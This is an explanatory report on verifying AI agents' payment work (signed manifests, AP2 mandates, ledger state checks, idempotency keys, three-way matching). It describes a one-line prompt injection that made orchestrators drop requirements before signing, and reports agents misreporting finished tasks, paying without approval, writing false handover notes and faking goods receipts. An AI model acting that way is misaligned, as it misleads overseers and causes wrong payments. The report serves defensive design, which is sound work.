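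A company can also sign an agent's requests to its tools before they run, though the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't require this. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that checks each request against a policy, signs it if it complies, verifies the signature, and records accepted requests in a log where later edits can be detected. In tests, the layer rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, repeated and forbidden requests. It could stop someone from resending the request for invoice 7781 and paying the supplier twice. A new request for $48,000 would still go through if the policy allowed it, and the design depends on no insider or attacker controlling the runtime.

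### When one agent hands work to another

Larger jobs often involve several agents. One, the orchestrator, reads the user's request and writes instructions for the others, and another combines their proposals into a decision. A requirement such as "pay only for goods received" passes through several messages, and an agent can drop or change it in any of them.

Chen and colleagues tested whether signatures help. The orchestrator quoted each requirement word for word and restated it as a rule that code could check. Ordinary code then signed the list, which they call a manifest. The receiving software verified the signature, and code compared the final decision with the rules. The 48 main tasks were small, invented examples from IT access, finance approval and vendor onboarding. The researchers mainly used Qwen3-8B and tested gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b on fewer tasks. All three are far weaker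 than the leading models of late 2026.

Signatures worked well against changes made in transit. When an intermediary altered an unsigned list, Qwen3-8B's final decision broke a requirement in 79.2% of runs. When the lists were signed, no decision broke a requirement, because the system stopped at the failed signature and never made one. For a payment, the supplier would have to wait while someone investigates, which is usually better than paying the wrong account.

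Code also caught more broken requirements than a second model did. Of 61 cases where Qwen3-8B's first decision broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7% and an LLM given the same list and decision caught 59.0%. The other two models produced too few such cases for a useful comparison.

The researchers then attacked the step before signing. They added one line to the text the orchestrator read. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The table shows how often the final decision broke a requirement in runs with signed lists.

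| Model | No attack | One line added before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

All 129 signed lists from the attacked runs passed verification, including those the attack had corrupted. With Qwen3-8B, the targeted requirement was missing or altered in 62.5% of the lists. Whenever a decision in the attacked runs broke a requirement, the list behind it was already wrong when the code signed it. When Qwen3-8B's system received a correct list in a separate test, none of its decisions broke a requirement.

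In accounts payable, the added line could arrive with the invoice. Suppose the supplier writes in the covering email that the buyer has agreed to pay in full despite the short delivery. If the orchestrator relies on that claim, it may write "pay $48,000" in the instructions, and every later agent will receive a genuine, signed instruction to overpay.

Chen and colleagues also tried checking, before the list was signed, for obligations in the request that the list didn't cover. The check identified obligations by words such as "must". It blocked every bad decision the attack had caused, but also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. They took some of the check's vocabulary from the attacks, so differently worded attacks might get through. For irreversible actions, they recommend that a person confirm the list before it is signed,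 but they didn't test this.

### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what someone authorised an agent to buy or pay. The best-known scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that process it. It includes a hash of the merchant's signed offer, so an agent can't reuse it for different goods. (Descriptions of the first version use other names, such as "cart mandate" and "intent mandate".)

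If the user is present, they see the exact purchase and sign both mandates. If they are absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which set limits and name the agent's public key. The agent then uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular purchase.

| Record | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, with goods and price | Merchant | Merchant |
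| Open mandates, with limits | Not needed | User |
| Closed mandates, for one purchase | User | Agent |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

The user signs on a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than an LLM, and ordinary code must also verify the mandates. Suppose AP2 covered invoice 7781 and a manager signed an open mandate to pay the pump supplier up to $46,000 by Friday. The agent could sign a payment of $45,600, but the processor would reject one of $48,000. If the manager had set the limit at $50,000 for convenience, both payments would pass. A mandate shows that a payment was within someone's authority, but whether the amount is correct depends on how carefully that person set the limits.

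AP2 also has the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in signed handoffs, because the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. They describe work by Louck and colleagues in which text in product descriptions led agents to assemble purchases the user hadn't intended, all with valid signatures. A user who reads the mandate carefully might notice this, but an absent user won't see the closed mandate.

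The specification lets one company play several or all of the roles. If the agent's operator also runs the approval screen and processes the payment, the signatures come from different keys but not from independent parties. The specification also forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the first, so that it can't use the same approval twice. This rule relies on the agent to comply, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that verify mandates would be wise to keep their own list of used ones.

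A mandate doesn't prove that the agent finished the job, because the user can authorise a payment that the agent never makes. AP2's payment receipt is closer to proof of completion, but the processor issues one after either accepting or rejecting the mandate, and even an acceptance doesn't establish that the money settled. For methods where the payer sends money directly, the specification has the merchant confirm that the funds arrived, which is better evidence because the merchant is the one being paid.

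A tool receipt is therefore evidence that the agent called a tool, and a mandate is evidence that it had the authority to act. Neither proves that the right supplier received the right amount. The table compares receipts and mandates on the six facts a manager would infer from "Invoice 7781 has been paid".

| Fact | Tool receipt | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | No evidence | Someone authorised a payment within these limits |
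| Posted | The ERP system's reply at the time | No evidence |
| Sent | Only if the tool contacts the bank and records its reply | No evidence |
| Settled | No evidence | No evidence |
| Right payee | The payee the agent entered | The payee or limits the signer approved |
| Right amount | The amount the agent entered | The amount or limit the signer approved |

A company with both the receipt and the mandate could at least compare them. If the receipt were for $48,000 and the mandate's limit were $46,000, the company could see that the agent had exceeded its authority.

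### Mandates in business payments in late 2026

Standards for mandates are unsettled. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes payment specifications in development that will draw on both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is working on its own way to share what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one.

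Business payments have begun to use related controls, mostly through the card networks. Visa reported in December 2025 that Ramp, which automates business payments, was using Visa's agent-payment system for corporate bills. In June 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, which uses Verifiable Intent to identify agents and lets organisations set spending limits that software enforces. It lists settlement and permission as separate functions. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that by November the two networks were competing to set the authorisation rules for agents that pay business invoices. The potential market is large, since nearly three-quarters of businesses still hadn't automated their supplier payments, according to the event page for PYMNTS's *B2B Payments 2026* (2026).

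PYMNTS's *ERP Platforms Embrace Payment Execution, Putting Bank Portals on Notice* (2026) reports that finance teams can increasingly approve, execute and reconcile payments without leaving their ERP systems. But public evidence that any ERP vendor issues or checks AP2 mandates is hard to find. The protocol's initial version also doesn't suit many supplier payments because, according to the AP2 overview, it supports "pull" payments such as cards, where the payee's side collects the money, while bank transfers are still on the roadmap. The payment file for invoice 7781 is an instruction for the bank to send $45,600, so no AP2 mandate would accompany it. The evidence of authority would be the approval history in the ERP system, and its value depends on whether the agent can edit it.

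## Reading the accounting system after the agent says it has finished

A state check queries the system's records after an action to see whether the intended result exists. For a payment, it reads the payables ledger instead of relying on the agent's report. A tool receipt preserves the ERP system's reply to a single call, but a later step may have cancelled or changed the payment, so a state check reads the ledger as it stands at the end.

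The company should write its verification query before the agent starts. Someone who writes it after reading the agent's report can easily end up testing what the agent did instead of what the company wanted. The query should also run under a separate login that can read the ledger but not change it, so the company can repeat the check as often as it likes without affecting the books. The agent should have no access to that login.

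### A check for invoice 7781

In plain words, the check passes only if all five of these conditions are true:

| Condition | Where the expected value comes from | A false report it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one payment document refers to invoice 7781 | The plan to pay this invoice once | The agent never requested the payment, or the ERP system rejected it |
| The payment is for $45,600 | The order, goods receipt and credit note | The agent paid $48,000 |
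| The payment names the supplier's approved bank account | A copy of the bank details from before the agent started | The agent used an account the supplier had closed |
| Invoice 7781 has no open balance | Always zero after full settlement of the debt | The agent created the payment but didn't apply it to the invoice |
| No other recent payment to this supplier has the same amount or order number | The supplier's payment history | The agent paid once under 7781 and again under 7718 |

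The last condition will sometimes flag a genuine repeat order, so a person has to review the cases it flags. The middle column matters because, if the check took the expected amount from the agent's message, a payment of $48,000 would match a claim of $48,000 and pass, even if both were wrong.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write such a check as a logical condition. For a task in which an agent records an invoice, with *S′* as the state of the system afterwards, the condition is

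*C*(*S′*) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is correct] ∧ [its amount is correct],

where ∧ means "and". A query that tests only whether the row exists will pass a half-written record. Software can't work out the other parts from the tool call alone, so someone who knows the business has to write them for each kind of task. This is manageable in accounts payable, where most payments can share one template.

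Even a complete check covers only the ERP system, so all five conditions can be true before any money has moved.

### A checker without the expected answer

A company could avoid writing queries by having a second model inspect the records. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *StateAct* on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in desktop software. When the main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, declares a task finished, the system starts a separate checker called the "finish gate". The gate receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so it can't be swayed by confident wording the way Advani's judges seem to have been.

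The gate has to find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. After a rejection, the agent has up to three rounds to try to fix the problem. In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A downloaded file contained all 14, but the calendar had saved only 8, and the gate caught the difference. The same kind of check should catch an agent that pays only 28 of 30 invoices.

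The gate rarely caught wrong values. Three tasks never reached it, and its final verdicts on the other 105 were:

| Gate's verdict | Fully correct results | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Fail | 1 | 8 |

About 28% of the results that reached the gate were fully correct, compared with 29% of those it passed, so a pass was almost no evidence that the whole task was right. The gate was more useful for sending work back. Without it, the share of fully correct tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, though that is only four tasks.

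The gate had no expected values, so it had to work out the right answer from the same sources as the agent, and it often made the same mistake. The researchers judged that only 14 of the 68 wrongly passed results had structural defects, such as a missing or misplaced file, that this kind of check could have caught. A gate given the instruction "pay invoice 7781" might open the invoice, find $48,000 and pass a payment of $48,000. The five-part query would fail that payment because someone worked out the correct amount beforehand.

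StateAct also doesn't fully enforce read-only access. The gate can't use the file editor, but it has a command line, which can normally change files. In a company, the ERP system's permissions should prevent the checker from writing to it.

### Checking an ERP system against a known answer

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo 19, a widely used open-source ERP system. Each task starts with a fresh database. When the agent stops, a program queries the database and grades its final state, regardless of the steps the agent took.

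In one of the easier tasks, four customers order a total of 32 office panels and the warehouse has 27, leaving it five short. Two of the four suppliers would deliver too late, and a third charges too much for the company to meet its minimum profit margin. The fourth has a minimum order of eleven, so the reference solution is to buy eleven, leaving six in stock. An agent that bought five from the expensive supplier could truthfully report that every customer would get their panels on time, despite having broken the margin rule.

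ERP-Bench runs an average of 84 checks per task on things such as delivery dates, supplier prices, minimum quantities and invoice amounts. Across 15,000 runs, agents met every constraint in 25.9% and also found the best possible solution in 17.4%. The strongest combination, GPT-5.5 working through code instead of the screen, met every constraint in 59.2% of its runs. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones are stronger. ERP-Bench doesn't grade agents' closing messages, so these results show how often agents failed, not how often they made false reports.

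Two of its checks would be useful in accounts payable. One tests whether the agent left unrelated customers, suppliers and products alone. A query that covers only invoice 7781 would miss an agent that paid it correctly but also altered another supplier's bank details.

The records used to check an agent's work may include some that the agent itself wrote. In ERP-Bench, agents can edit the price on a purchase order, so an agent could appear to save money by typing a lower price. The checking program therefore recalculates spending from the suppliers' offers and separately checks that the price on the order matches the offer.

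Agents can write records that don't match events. In one run, GLM-5.1 marked components as received before the suppliers could have delivered them, then processed the manufacturing orders. The run failed several checks on delivery timing, but a query that relied on the goods receipts would have shown the components in stock.

If the agent can edit supplier records, it can replace the pump supplier's account number and then pay the new account. A query that compares the payment with the current supplier record will find a match. Giving the checker a read-only login doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the checker from changing the ledger. The check for invoice 7781 therefore compares the payment with a copy of the bank details from before the run, which the company must keep where the agent can't access it.

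### When the check and the task disagree

A check can also test the wrong thing. Rana and Ivanov call it "artifact drift" when a benchmark's instruction, starting data, reference solution and checks describe slightly different tasks. They cite a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark Advani used.

Anchor, the method used to build ERP-Bench, produces each task's instruction, starting data, reference solution and checks from a single source. An expert describes a business process, and an engineer turns the description into constraints and an objective, such as minimizing spending. A solver either finds the best solution or discards the task as impossible. Ordinary code then generates all four parts from the solved version. When the researchers tested all 300 tasks, an agent that did nothing always scored zero and the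 reference solution always scored full marks.

A company can copy both tests. The check for invoice 7781 should fail when run before the agent starts, and pass when run on a correct payment in a test copy of the ERP system. Repeating the second test after each software update would show whether the update had changed, for example, how the system marks a cleared invoice.

Copying the single source is riskier. If the company generates both the agent's instruction and the state check from one approved payment proposal, the two will always match. If that proposal wrongly lists $48,000, the agent will overpay and the check will pass. Rana and Ivanov likewise acknowledge that a mistake in the shared specification reaches everything built from it. For payments, it seems safer to take the expected amount from the order, receipt and credit note, and to stop if it differs from the proposal.

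### Giving the agent access to the check

The agent can also query the records itself before it reports. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) measured how much this helps by comparing pairs of runs with the same task, model and fault, changing only what the tools offered. In 144 of these pairs, the tool's reply misstated the outcome. It might report success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. The agent could check the actual state in only one run of each of these pairs.

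Access to the check reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 38). The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors. In a smaller test of 27 pairs, where the system completed only part of a change but the reply overstated it, the check improved the accuracy of final claims by 52 points. Wang caused all the faults deliberately, so these figures measure how much a check helps when a reply is wrong, not how often that happens in practice.

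GPT-5.6 Sol's result is a weak argument for skipping the check. If a cautious agent says it couldn't confirm the payment, the manager still has to find out whether the supplier is owed $45,600. GPT-5.6 Sol also may not be as cautious in other work, since it often overclaimed in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews.

In Wang's design, the agent reads the result of the check before writing its own report, which helps if the agent is honestly mistaken. To guard against a deceptive agent, the company should send the result directly to the manager.

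### Payments with an unknown outcome

Sometimes even an honest and careful agent can't tell what happened. Suppose it asks the ERP system or a payment service to pay a supplier $45,600, and no reply arrives before the time limit. The request may have been lost, leaving the supplier unpaid, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, but if it gives up, the supplier may stay unpaid.

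Wang expresses the problem in terms of what the agent can observe. If *O*(*s*) is what the agent observes when the system is in state *s*, then after a timeout

*O*(paid) = *O*(not paid).

The two states require different actions but look identical to the agent, so better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice. A company can either give the agent a way to tell the states apart or make the same action safe in both.

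A state check does the first. Mansoor and colleagues built software that runs one before any retry, with three possible answers:

1. If the intended result exists, the software reports success and doesn't retry.
2. If the result is definitely missing, it retries.
3. If the answer is unclear, it waits and checks again.

The third answer is necessary because some systems take time to show a change. A query may read a copy of the database that doesn't yet include the payment, and a checker that reported the payment as "missing" would trigger a duplicate.

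They tested the software with Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator, using 25 runs for each condition. On the invoice-recording task, at the highest fault level, the agent created duplicates in 76% of runs without the software and 20% with it. The 76% figure is high partly because the researchers had told the agent in those runs to retry without checking. The agent still reached the required final state in 96% of the runs without the software, so a check that looked only for a correct invoice record would have passed nearly all of them, including most of those with duplicates. This is why the check for invoice 7781 also looks for a second payment.

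An agent that checks the system before retrying can still duplicate an action if the first request is delayed. In a test from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts and published again. The first request then took effect, leaving two posts, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra faced the same type of fault and ended with one post. If the request had been a $45,600 payment, the duplicate would have paid out another $45,600.

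### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. A payment isn't naturally idempotent, but a payment service can make it so with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to each intended payment. For invoice 7781, it would work like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the company's software creates a key such as "invoice-7781-payment-1" and saves it.
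2. The software sends the payment request with the key.
3. The service pays $45,600 and stores the result under that key, but its reply gets lost.
4. The software sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and makes the payment at step 5. The retry is safe in both cases, even though neither the agent nor the software has determined which one applies. In another run from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Claude Opus 5.5 attached a key before a timeout, then retried without checking, and only one post appeared.

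Wang compared tools with and without such protections in tests where the system completed an action but lost the reply. The protections reduced duplicates by 57 percentage points across 72 pairs, though GPT-5.6 Sol benefited less than the other models.

The key has to stay the same on every attempt. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. A retry in the next time period, or by a second agent that takes over the job, would get a new key and could pay again. An LLM that reworded the payment reference would also change the key, because the contents would be different. Stripe's developer guide, *Advanced error handling*, suggests deriving the key from a business object such as a shopping cart. A key made from an invoice number and a payment number would also stay the same across retries, and would still allow a company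 to pay one invoice in two planned instalments.

Keys also expire. Stripe guarantees to keep them for only 24 hours in the older version of its interface, and a request with an expired key can execute as a new payment. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the longest possible delay between attempts must therefore fit within the time the service keeps the key. An agent that stops on Friday evening and resumes on Monday morning would miss a 24-hour limit. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one, and recommends checking its records to find out what happened.

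If Stripe's server fails partway through a payment request, it may store an error under the request's idempotency key and return the same error on each retry, even though the payment may have gone through. Someone then has to look up the payment, so a company that uses these keys still needs the state check.

Some connections don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found this gap in the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a standard for purchases by agents. The protocol's ordinary web interface requires a key to complete a checkout, but its MCP version, designed for AI models, makes the key optional. In the paper's formal model, repeating a request without a key could repeat both the payment and the order. A company should have its software add the key rather than rely on the agent to include it.

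### A correct payment without approval

All five conditions can be true even if the agent paid invoice 7781 before anyone approved the payment.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for this kind of "corrupt success" in tau-bench's airline and retail tasks. They took runs that the benchmark had scored as successful and had GPT-5 compare each transcript with the company's rules and the agent's tool results. The share of successes with at least one violation ranged from 27% for GPT-5 on retail tasks to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks. They reviewed all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

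These figures cover more than skipped approvals, because Cao and colleagues also counted agents that misstated a rule, invented a price or left a question unanswered. In about 50 of the 131 airline cases, the agent did or decided something the rules didn't allow, which is closer to paying without approval. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026.

In one case, a customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to put a flight refund on a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent sent the $2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking. The benchmark gave it full marks because the gift card happened to be the method in the expected answer. In another case, GPT-5 read a record that listed a customer as a regular member, then wrote "Gold member" in its handover note to a human colleague. It also got full marks because the database was unchanged. An accounts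 payable agent could similarly tell an approver, falsely, that a supplier had confirmed its new bank account, and a query of the ledger wouldn't detect it.

To cover approvals, the company can add a sixth condition to the check, that someone with the authority to approve $45,600 for this account did so before the payment, and that nobody changed the amount or account afterwards. An approval added the next day would leave the invoice looking just as closed and approved. As before, the agent must not be able to edit the approval history.

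A check after payment may also come too late to recover the money. The ERP system can test the same condition at the moment of payment and block the payment if the condition is false. Wang tested similar safeguards in 72 pairs of runs where a record or the agent's permissions changed between planning and acting. Tools that enforced the current conditions reduced unsafe actions by 50 percentage points. For invoice 7781, such a safeguard could block the payment if the agent had read the balance as $48,000 just before a colleague posted the credit note.

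## Three-way matching when agents handle the documents

The state check for invoice 7781 works only if the company already knows that the right amount is $45,600. That figure comes from the three-way match of order, goods receipt and invoice. ERP systems have run this match automatically for many years, with people creating the documents and sorting out the mismatches, but agents can now do both jobs.

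### The quantity and price tests

An ERP system matches an invoice line by line. Invoice 7781 has one line, for 400 pumps at $120. In SAP's ERP software, according to the training lesson SAP's *Entering Invoices with Variances*, the quantity test compares the billed quantity with the quantity that the company has received but not yet been billed for:

quantity variance = billed − (received − already billed) = 400 − (380 − 0) = 20 pumps.

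The "already billed" term protects against double billing. Once the company has posted an invoice for all 380 pumps, a second invoice for the same delivery has no unbilled pumps left to match.

The price test divides the invoice amount by the billed quantity and compares the result with the unit price on the order. Here $48,000 / 400 is $120, so the price passes. If the supplier had corrected the quantity to 380 but left the total at $48,000, the quantity would pass, but the price would be $126.32 and fail.

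Small differences aren't worth investigating, so companies set tolerances. SAP can measure a quantity variance in money, which for the pumps is 20 × $120, or $2,400. With a limit of $100, the system would stop this invoice but silently accept one that billed for a missing $12 box of screws.

Whether an invoice falls within a percentage tolerance depends on which quantities the system compares. Oracle's *Invoice Tolerances* lists separate settings for the excess over the quantity ordered and the excess over the quantity received. The supplier billed for the 400 pumps ordered, but only 380 were received, so the excess is zero against the order and 5.26% against the receipt. The table applies each setting separately.

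| Tolerance | Most pumps the supplier can bill for | Result for invoice 7781 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% over received | 380 | Held |
| 5% over received | 399 | Held |
| 10% over received | 418 | Passes, and the company overpays $2,400 |
| 0% over ordered | 400 | Passes, and the company overpays $2,400 |
| Over received, switched on but left blank | No limit | Passes, and the company overpays $2,400 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because Oracle allows any variance when the tolerance is blank and none when it is zero. Even with the 5% setting, a supplier that delivered 380 pumps and billed for 399 would collect $2,280 for pumps it never sent.

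Microsoft's *Three-way matching* describes a rule that lets prices vary within a tolerance but counts any difference between the billed and received quantities as a matching error.

### What happens to the disputed $2,400

When a variance exceeds the upper limit, SAP still lets the company post the invoice but blocks payment until someone releases it. An agent could therefore truthfully report that it had posted invoice 7781 while payment was still blocked. The block covers the whole invoice even if only one line is wrong, so SAP would hold all $48,000.

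SAP's *Reducing Invoices* describes a feature that lets the company pay the undisputed part. The system posts the invoice at $48,000 and a credit memo for $2,400 in a second document, leaving $45,600 to pay.

Many ERP systems track the difference in a goods received/invoice received (GR/IR) clearing account, which links the two events when they happen at different times or for different amounts. For the pumps, the entries would be:

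| Event | Debit | Credit | Clearing account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse posts 380 pumps | Stock $45,600 | GR/IR $45,600 | $45,600 credit |
| Company posts invoice 7781 | GR/IR $48,000 | Accounts payable $48,000 | $2,400 debit |
| Company posts the credit memo | Accounts payable $2,400 | GR/IR $2,400 | Zero |

After the second entry, the $2,400 balance is the amount the supplier has billed for pumps the warehouse hasn't received. SAP's software then treats another delivery as due. If none is coming, someone has to clear the balance, for example by posting a credit memo.

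Other entries also bring the account to zero. Someone could post a receipt for twenty pumps that never arrived, or move the $2,400 to an expense account without evidence. The second is a plug entry, an unsupported entry made only so that the totals agree. An agent told to clear the account before month-end could make either entry and truthfully report a zero balance, so a reviewer has to look at the entry that cleared the account and the document behind it.

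### Which false reports a match can catch

Matching tests whether the company owes the money before it pays, not whether the payment later happened. Suppose invoice 7781 passes at $45,600 and the agent then reports paying it. The match result is the same if the agent never requested the payment, if the ERP system rejected the request, or if the receiving bank sent the money back. All 30 invoices could match even if the agent paid only 28 of them.

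Three-way matching catches some errors in which an agent uses the wrong record, payee or amount. It catches a billed quantity or price that differs from the other documents, and it will usually catch an invoice that the agent attached to the wrong order. It can't catch the error if an invoice passes the match at $45,600 and the agent then types $48,000 into a separate payment screen. The company can prevent this by having the ERP system take the payment amount from the matched invoice.

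Matching also doesn't establish who owns the bank account being paid. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, exploited this kind of gap with no AI involved. According to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Two large technology companies, later identified as Google and Facebook, then received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer and directed them to send those accounts what they owed for genuine goods and services. They sent more than $120 million between 2013 and 2015. Rimasauskas also arranged for banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain the large transfers. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2019 and was sentenced to five years in prison.

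The debts in this case were real, although people often describe it as a fake-invoice fraud. A genuine order, a genuine receipt and an invoice for the right amount could all have matched while the money went to the wrong company. To catch the change of account, someone would have had to phone the manufacturer on a number that didn't come from the emails.

### Why the match works, and what agents change

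Three parties with different interests normally create the documents. The supplier wants to be paid, the buyer answers for the price on the order, and the warehouse answers for its stock. If warehouse staff record 400 pumps when they have 380, the next stock count will come up 20 short. A supplier that bills for missing pumps therefore has its invoice checked against a count by people who gain nothing from agreeing with it. The match fails if the supplier and the warehouse collude, or if one person can write two of the documents.

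An agent that writes or repairs documents can do the same without intending any fraud. The study by Dhanyamraju and colleagues at SAP includes a catalogue of 200 agents for business tasks. The research catalogue is sanitised and the agents are simulated, so it shows how a software company's researchers divide up the work, not what companies actually run. One agent performs two- and three-way matches. A "Missing Receipts Agent" handles invoices that are stuck because the ERP system has no goods receipt. It can locate the receipt, "prompt receipt creation" or recommend another way forward. Other agents clear the GR/IR account and execute payments.

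Suppose invoice 7781 arrives before the warehouse has recorded its count. A chain of such agents could go wrong like this:

1. The matching agent finds an order and an invoice for 400 pumps but no receipt, and the ERP system blocks payment.
2. The missing-receipts agent asks for a receipt so that the invoice can proceed.
3. A busy warehouse clerk, or another agent, copies the 400 from the invoice into a new receipt.
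4. The ERP system removes the block, and the payment agent pays $48,000.

The fourth step may not need a human decision. SAP describes a setup in which a background job lifts the block once someone posts the missing receipt. The three documents now agree, and the clearing account is at zero. But the receipt was based on the invoice it was supposed to check, so the company won't find the error until someone counts the pumps.

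The catalogue doesn't specify how the agent prompts a receipt. A request to count the delivery is harmless and probably useful, since warehouses do post receipts late, but a request to "post the 400 pumps on invoice 7781" makes it easy for the clerk to copy the number without counting. It would be safer to leave the billed quantity out of the request and to stop every agent in the chain from posting receipts itself. The company could also list receipts for exactly the billed quantity that were created after a block. Many will be legitimate, but a sample would be worth checking against the carrier's delivery notes.

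The danger isn't hypothetical for agents with enough access, as GLM-5.1's premature receipts in ERP-Bench showed.

Agents can weaken the other two documents as well. If an invoice arrives without an order, an agent can create the order from the invoice, and the two will then agree. An agent that reads invoices can also change a quantity that looks wrong because it differs from the order. Sage Intacct's *2026 R2 intelligent 3 way matching automation* describes an accounting product in which AI matches the documents and flags the lines that differ, and the user then edits them or posts the exceptions. If an agent takes over the user's part, the company should keep the supplier's original invoice where the agent can't change it, so that someone can check the agent's edits against it.

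Assigning a separate agent to each document doesn't restore the three interests. If all the agents read the same invoice and have the goal of getting it processed, none of them has to explain the missing pumps the way the warehouse clerk does.

### A match that never looked at the receipt

An agent can also report that a match passed when it didn't perform one. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) presents a system that diagnoses agents' mistakes from records of their work, and illustrates it with a $45,000 consulting invoice. The example is invented, so it shows how a match can fail but not how often agents fail this way.

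In the example, an accounts payable clerk asks an agent to validate the invoice before payment. The agent reads the company's written procedure, which calls for a three-way match of order, receipt and invoice. It looks up the supplier and then the purchase order. The order is also for $45,000, and the agent concludes, "3-way match criterion satisfied." It never looks for a receipt, so at best it has performed a two-way match.

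The agent also overlooks warnings in its search results. A flag on the supplier's record requires procurement staff to review its invoices, and the order shows their approval as pending. The written procedure requires extra review only above $50,000, but the company had lowered that limit to $25,000 for professional services a few months earlier. The agent follows the old procedure and tells the clerk that all the checks passed. The clerk pays, and internal auditors later object.

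Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the outdated procedure, and their system recommends updating it. They don't mention the missing receipt in their diagnosis. Under the updated procedure, the invoice would go to procurement, but the agent could still claim a three-way match after reading only two documents. A search for errors would also miss this, because all five of the agent's tool calls succeeded.

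This failure is easy to prevent if the ERP system performs the match and the agent only reports the result. If the agent has to do the matching, ordinary code can check the tool receipts to see whether the agent queried the goods-receipt records. The procurement flag should also be a condition in code that blocks payment, because an agent may read a warning and still ignore it.

### How well agents screen invoices

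Published tests of agents on this work are scarce. In the closest one, *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build an invoice-screening agent and then tested the result. The agent had to compare 60 new supplier invoices with what the company had agreed, flag those that a person should review, and explain why. The model building it had to learn the rules by questioning a simulated business user, and the practice data contained no examples of several types of fault.

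The score combines the accuracy of the flags (30%), the share of faulty invoices flagged (30%), the type of fault identified (20%) and the quality of the explanation (20%). Each model built three agents, and Srivastava and colleagues counted only the worst of the three results on each invoice. This penalises models whose agents vary in quality. "Self-tuning" in the table means that the researchers told the model to write its own tests and use them to improve the agent.

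| Model | Software it worked in | Score without self-tuning | Score with self-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | The researchers' own | 97% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 55% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The researchers' own | 33% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 13% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | The researchers' own | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 81% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | The researchers' own | 19% | 15% |

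The scores vary too much to rank the models or to recommend self-tuning. Across all seven tasks in the benchmark, the researchers detected no effect from self-tuning on any model they tested for it. But the 97% shows that a model from earlier in 2026 could screen these invoices well, and newer models are stronger. Two people who built screeners with help from Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 99%. Opus 4.8 working alone averaged 72% over three builds, on a measure that doesn't single out the worst result. The hard part seems to be building a good screener reliably.

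The builder's own tests are a poor guide to how well a screener works. In one round of self-tuning on the invoice task, Opus 4.8's score on its own tests rose by 54.9 points while its score on the benchmark's invoices didn't change. That is a single case, but in 65% of builds across the benchmark, the builder reached a near-perfect score on tests it had written, typically with only seven or eight examples. A company should therefore test a screener on invoices that the builder hasn't seen, with planted faults of several kinds.

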